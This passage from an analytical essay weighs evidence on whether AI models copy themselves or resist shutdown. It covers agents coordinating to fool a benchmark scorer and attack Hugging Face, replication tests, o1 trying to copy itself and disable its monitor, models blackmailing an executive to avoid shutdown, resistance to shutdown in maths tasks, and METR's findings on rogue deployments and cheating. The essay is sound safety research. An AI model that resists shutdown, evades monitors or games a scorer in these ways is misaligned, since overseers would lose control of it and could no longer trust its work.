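Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were using the board. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also developed signals for claiming, pausing and vetoing work on shared systems, but coordination sometimes failed and they came into conflict.

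Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest. This resembles the self-sacrifice Shulman predicted, though the sacrifice was often small. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and urged at least one to volunteer, arguing that it had no score left to lose. METR also found a general inclination to help "peers", even though the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

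Copies can also share a mistake, as this group did. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the benchmark required. But after reading a paper about the benchmark, they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, so they didn't rely on this method. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get around a safeguard that didn't exist, and the attack on Hugging Face began as an attempt to learn more about the scorer. Having many instances didn't correct the error, and the message board may have helped to spread it.

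The incident is good evidence that instances of one model can coordinate on a large scale without a human plan. It is less clear how much they gained. They reached some intermediate results that METR thinks a single agent probably couldn't have, but during the period METR studied they never found the general method of fooling the scorer they were looking for. The 90% figure also covers only agents that had already spent hours on the board, and most of the agents OpenAI launched never used it.

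We can learn much less from the incident about long-term shared goals. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so a general way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them. Their common aim came from the benchmark, and agents with different final goals could have cooperated for the same reason. Their goals also had little time to drift apart. METR studied less than a week of their activity, and many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know. Testing whether instances of one model keep a common goal would require separating them for much longer, giving them work that encouraged different goals, and seeing whether they still cooperated. The agents also didn't multiply by copying themselves, since OpenAI had launched them all.

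## Whether present AI systems copy themselves to avoid shutdown

The Hugging Face attack involved no self-copying, but researchers have tested directly whether AI models can copy themselves, and whether models resist when someone is about to switch them off. To see how much these experiments tell us about the redundancy argument, we can ask four questions about each:

1. Capability: could the system copy itself?
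2. Instruction: did someone tell it to?
3. Motive: did it copy itself to protect a goal?
4. Independence: did it seek several places that no single event or decision could shut down?

A case bears directly on the redundancy argument only if the answers on both motive and independence are yes. A system that copies itself on instruction has the ability to do so, but the instruction already explains why it did. Suppose systems obey such an instruction 60% of the time, whether or not they have a goal to protect. Seeing a system obey then doesn't change the odds that it has such a goal.

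Copying without an instruction is stronger evidence than copying on instruction, but the AI may be making copies to increase output rather than for protection. An AI can also copy itself to protect a goal without creating redundancy. For example, an AI forester that moves from a failing machine to a sound one and deletes the original has one copy before the move and one after.

A model that never copies itself is not a counterexample to the argument either, because it may lack the ability, or its task may end too soon for copies to be useful.

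### Copying on instruction

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the RepliBench benchmark. It divides replication into four parts, as listed in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025): obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting up a copy on other computers, and keeping it running there. The institute later reported that success rates in controlled settings on some of the capabilities needed for replication had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

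That is fast progress, but an agent that does well on each part can still fail at the whole process. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of completing each of the four parts, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that Xudong Pan and colleagues tested the whole process and found that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves from start to finish.

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported a harder test in which it instructed several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4, to break into another computer on a test network and copy themselves onto it. Landymore reports in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that some succeeded, transferring both the weights and the software around them. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told The Guardian that we are rapidly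 approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

The experiment supports a much weaker claim, because Palisade had put the weaknesses in the network for the models to find. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist not involved in the study, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. He added that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be conspicuous.

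The test showed that some models can copy themselves to one other machine when told to. It didn't give them a goal that the copy would protect, and Palisade controlled the network both machines were on.

### Copying to keep a service running

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents would copy themselves when nobody mentioned copying. They used 21 models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. Each model ran as a service on a cluster of cloud computers and had permission to manage that cluster. They ran each model ten times in each of two scenarios.

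In one scenario, requests piled up and the agent had to bring its workload back to a healthy level. Starting more instances is the usual remedy for an overloaded service and isn't alarming in itself, so Zhang and colleagues counted how often an agent started more than the task required. Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 both fixed the overload in every run. Qwen started 66 new instances over the ten runs and exceeded the requirement every time, while Claude started 20 and never exceeded it.

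Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the 21 models show a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication under operational pressure. In the overload scenario, 14 models exceeded the requirement at least once in ten runs, but only seven did so in at least half of their runs. However, 14 models exceeded it in at least half of their runs in at least one of the two scenarios, so the conclusion doesn't depend on models that did so only occasionally.

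Zhang and colleagues also tested four of the models with a ban on using any cluster resources, and then with both the ban and a warning that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. o4-mini started new instances in nine of ten runs without the ban, two of ten with it, and three of ten with both the ban and the warning. They interpret this as a worrying tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake. But if the warning had no effect and o4-mini's true rate under the ban were 20%, it would still start new instances in three or more of ten runs about 32% of the time.

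None of the other three models copied itself more often after the warning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet obeyed the ban throughout, and Qwen3-32b without reasoning broke it in nine out of ten runs, both with and without the warning. In Zhang and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 4 started new instances in every run despite the ban, although they write that the Claude models stopped copying entirely.

In the other scenario, an automated process kept removing the agent's instances to free up resources, though the agent had been told to keep its service continuously available. Adding instances to the same group worked only briefly because the process kept shrinking that group, so the agent had to set up a separate group to succeed. Eleven of the 21 models created more copies than they needed in at least three of ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4, which had never done so in the overload scenario, did so in nine.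 Only seven models ever completed the move to a separate group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning did best, succeeding in seven of ten runs.

Liu, Yu and colleagues published the results of a termination-threat test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026). The instructions, models and success rates match those of the test described above, so these are two accounts of one experiment and don't confirm each other. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and other recent models for several risks, but the newest model in the copying test dates from May 2025.

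The agent's motive in the termination scenario is unclear. Its instructions made availability its primary mission, and the service it had to keep available was the agent itself, so an agent that cared only about doing its job would behave exactly like one that wanted to survive. The researchers could have distinguished the two motives by letting the agent hand the service over to an unrelated program that worked just as well, since only an agent devoted to the job should accept this.

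Some of the extra copies were clearly mistakes. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a working separate group, but when the original group kept shrinking, it built another new group as if the first new one had failed. In the overload scenario, Qwen3-8b created more copies than required in five of ten runs with step-by-step reasoning and in seven of ten without it. One run suggests how reasoning might reduce the excess. When the workload stayed high, the model's reasoning included the possibility that the new instances were not ready yet, and it checked before adding more. Reasoning therefore seems more likely to have made the model less hasty than to have changed a plan about survival.

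The copies had little independence from one another in any of these cases. Moving to a separate group protected the agent from one common-mode failure, the process that was shrinking the original group, but every copy stayed in the same cluster, where one operator could stop them all. The closed models, such as Claude and GPT-4o, copied only the agent software and not their weights. Each copy still sent its requests to the developer's model, so the developer could have stopped every copy by cutting off access.

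The experiment is more useful as a warning about accidents. Zhang and colleagues note that individual developers often give agents such direct control over a cluster, and mention a misconfigured agent that added instances to a user's cluster indefinitely.

### Copying when a goal is under threat

In December 2024, Apollo Research published a test of OpenAI's o1 model that came closer to the redundancy argument. Apollo gave o1 a strongly worded goal and left messages for it to find, implying that it wasn't performing as intended and would soon be replaced. In about 2% of the tests, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with the replacement, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. In about 5%, it tried to disable the system that monitored it.

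Nobody had told o1 to copy itself, and a copy could have protected its goal, so that may have been its motive. But the prompt had given o1 the goal and strongly encouraged it to pursue it. When Apollo removed that encouragement, attempts to disable the monitoring fell below 1%. Apollo also describes the tests as measuring capability rather than propensity, so the 2% doesn't estimate how often o1 would try to copy itself in ordinary use. And o1 was trying to outlast one replacement, which takes only one copy in the right place.

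### Resisting shutdown

Far more experiments have tested whether models resist shutdown than whether they copy themselves. As the earlier calculations showed, resistance and copying are largely substitutes, so the resistance experiments can't show whether a model would spread backups. They are relevant to Premise 1 because they test whether models act on a reason to keep running.

In June 2025, Anthropic published a test of 16 models from several companies. Each model worked for a fictional firm and learned from its emails that an executive planned to shut the model down that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the models to reach their goals. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone made the behaviour rarer but didn't end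 it. In a May 2026 follow-up, Anthropic found that training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and more recent Claude models scored at or near zero on the original test.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade ran a simpler experiment. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and, partway through, warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

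Instructions to comply greatly reduced resistance, but the effect varied by model. A request to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the instructions added that Grok 4 should accept the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, resistance was still 67%. It fell to 2% only when the instructions gave the shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

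Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The shutdown warning came before the model had submitted its answers, so complying meant leaving the assigned task unfinished. Over 1,000 runs in each condition, the team measured how often the model complied at once:

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
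| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7% of runs, but it didn't necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93%. Google DeepMind counted any other action as non-compliance, including trying to submit answers early or save them. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

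The clearer instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. But a thousand runs without a failure are still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or some 3,000 failures in a million runs. The team doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere. It also tested Palisade's clearer instructions in its own set-up and confirmed that they were less effective.

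### Self-preservation, task completion or confusion?

If Gemini valued survival for its own sake, it should have resisted after finishing the maths and resisted most when it faced being wiped, but it did neither. Google DeepMind concludes that the original resistance came from ambiguous instructions, and that this set-up provides little evidence of self-preservation as a final goal. The team admits that the results do not rule out a mild preference for survival that instructions override. Gemini may also have recognised that the threat to wipe it was fictional, which would make its response weaker evidence against self-preservation.

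The same results fit an instrumental reason very well. By the earlier formula, resisting shutdown helps only if the goal fares better with the agent (*A*) than without it (*B*). Once the maths is finished, *A* equals *B*, so resisting gains nothing. If the instructions put shutdown above the maths, resisting means failing the more important part of the assignment, so *A* drops below *B*. A rational agent that cared only about its assignment would resist in the first condition and comply in the last three.

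Some commenters on the DeepMind post objected to "ambiguity" as the explanation. In their view, the models do reason that staying on would help with the task, but an explicit instruction outweighs this. They expect such reasoning to have more influence as developers train models on longer tasks. People can add an instruction about shutdown, but they can't foresee every other harmful step that might help a model finish its work.

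Someone replying in the same discussion distinguished two kinds of instrumental reasoning. In the narrow kind, a model infers that shutdown would stop its current task. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The maths experiments are consistent with the narrow kind alone, so on this view they are not evidence of the general kind. The objectors answered that the theory needs only the narrow kind, because staying on is useful for so many different tasks.

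This reflects a disagreement about where a model's goals come from. If people set the goals in each conversation, they can also set limits, and the model will drop both when the conversation ends. A model that acquired lasting goals in training would have a reason to survive that persists across conversations, and an instruction might not remove it. The redundancy argument mainly concerns models with lasting goals, since short-lived goals give a model little reason to copy itself. These experiments tested only goals that came from prompts.

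There is also good evidence that Gemini was sometimes confused about the shutdown message. Google DeepMind used another model to classify Gemini's reasoning in the runs where it didn't comply at once. In 33% of them, Gemini considered that the message might be part of the real challenge. When Gemini was told in advance to comply, fewer runs failed, but the share among those was 89%. Many of these runs may therefore show a model mistaking the shutdown message for part of its task.

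Believing that a scenario is a test doesn't always have this effect. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the scenario as real in its reasoning. So artificial tests could exaggerate resistance in one case and hide it in another.

Palisade's researchers suggest that the behaviour may partly come from training on maths and coding problems, which mainly rewards the right final answer. A model trained this way could learn to work around obstacles, including a shutdown. None of the research groups claims that today's models have an interest in continuing to exist.

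Models that save copies of themselves may also be imitating people. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which models acted to protect other models. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned from human data to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, a model might protect another system even when doing so does not serve the model's own goal. An experimenter who sees a model save a copy of itself would have to rule out both explanations before concluding that the model was protecting its goal.

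The models' resistance to shutdown in the maths experiments seems best explained by their trying to complete the task, combined with confusion about their instructions. A desire to survive for its own sake would not explain why the resistance ended when the task was finished or the instruction was clear. The experiments modestly support Premise 1, because some models behaved as if their assignment gave them a reason to keep running. They don't support the claim that the models would want copies elsewhere.

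### What agents could do inside an AI company

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether agents already working inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

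METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. An AI that can start a hidden copy may therefore be unable to keep it running once people take serious countermeasures, and the benefit that Premise 4 describes requires the copy to last.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video explainer, describes why it is so much harder for a rogue agent to last. The agent would have to do many things right, including staying unnoticed, keeping its access and maintaining backups, and then survive an investigation in which all the records had to be consistent. If this took 50 steps, each with a 98% chance of going unnoticed, the agent would get through all of them only 36% of the time. In practice, the agents made obvious mistakes, and the best models Anthropic used internally did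 little better than chance at telling good strategies for evading oversight from bad ones. A tester whom METR placed inside Anthropic estimated that the company would catch a model acting against it within days, or at most weeks.

The likely motive also differs from the one in the redundancy argument. According to 80,000 Hours, a model that started a rogue deployment in mid-2026 would mainly do so to get more computing power for a task it was struggling to finish. METR had found that agents often tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, and on one programming task Claude Opus 4.6 did so in about 80% of attempts. Copies made for this purpose would help the model get more done rather than protect it from shutdown. They would also run on the company's own computers, where one operator could stop them all.

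METR describes several limits of its assessment. Any company could withdraw without explanation, and could remove non-public information about itself. METR held back some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't central to its conclusions. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its findings may not hold for newer models. It tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

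### The studies and the four questions

None of the studies gives a clear yes on both motive and independence:

| Study | Could it copy itself? | Did someone tell it to? | Did it do so to protect a goal? | Did it seek several independent places? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench | Some of the necessary steps | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Palisade's copying test, May 2026 | Yes, for some models on a weak network | Yes | Not tested | No, one other machine |
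| Zhang and colleagues, overload | Yes, for most models, though closed ones copied no weights | No, but the task called for more instances | No, the copies handled extra work | No, one cluster |
| Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, termination threat | Yes, for most models, though closed ones copied no weights | No, but they had to keep the service running | Unclear, since the service was the agent | No, one cluster |
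| Apollo's test of o1 | It tried to in about 2% of tests | No, but the prompt pressed it to pursue its goal | Possibly | No |
| Schlatter and colleagues | Not tested | No | They resisted shutdown, probably to finish the task | Not tested |
| Google DeepMind | Not tested | No | The resistance ended when instructions were clear | Not tested |
| METR, four AI companies | Plausibly a small deployment, but not a robust one | No | More likely to gain computing power | Not shown |
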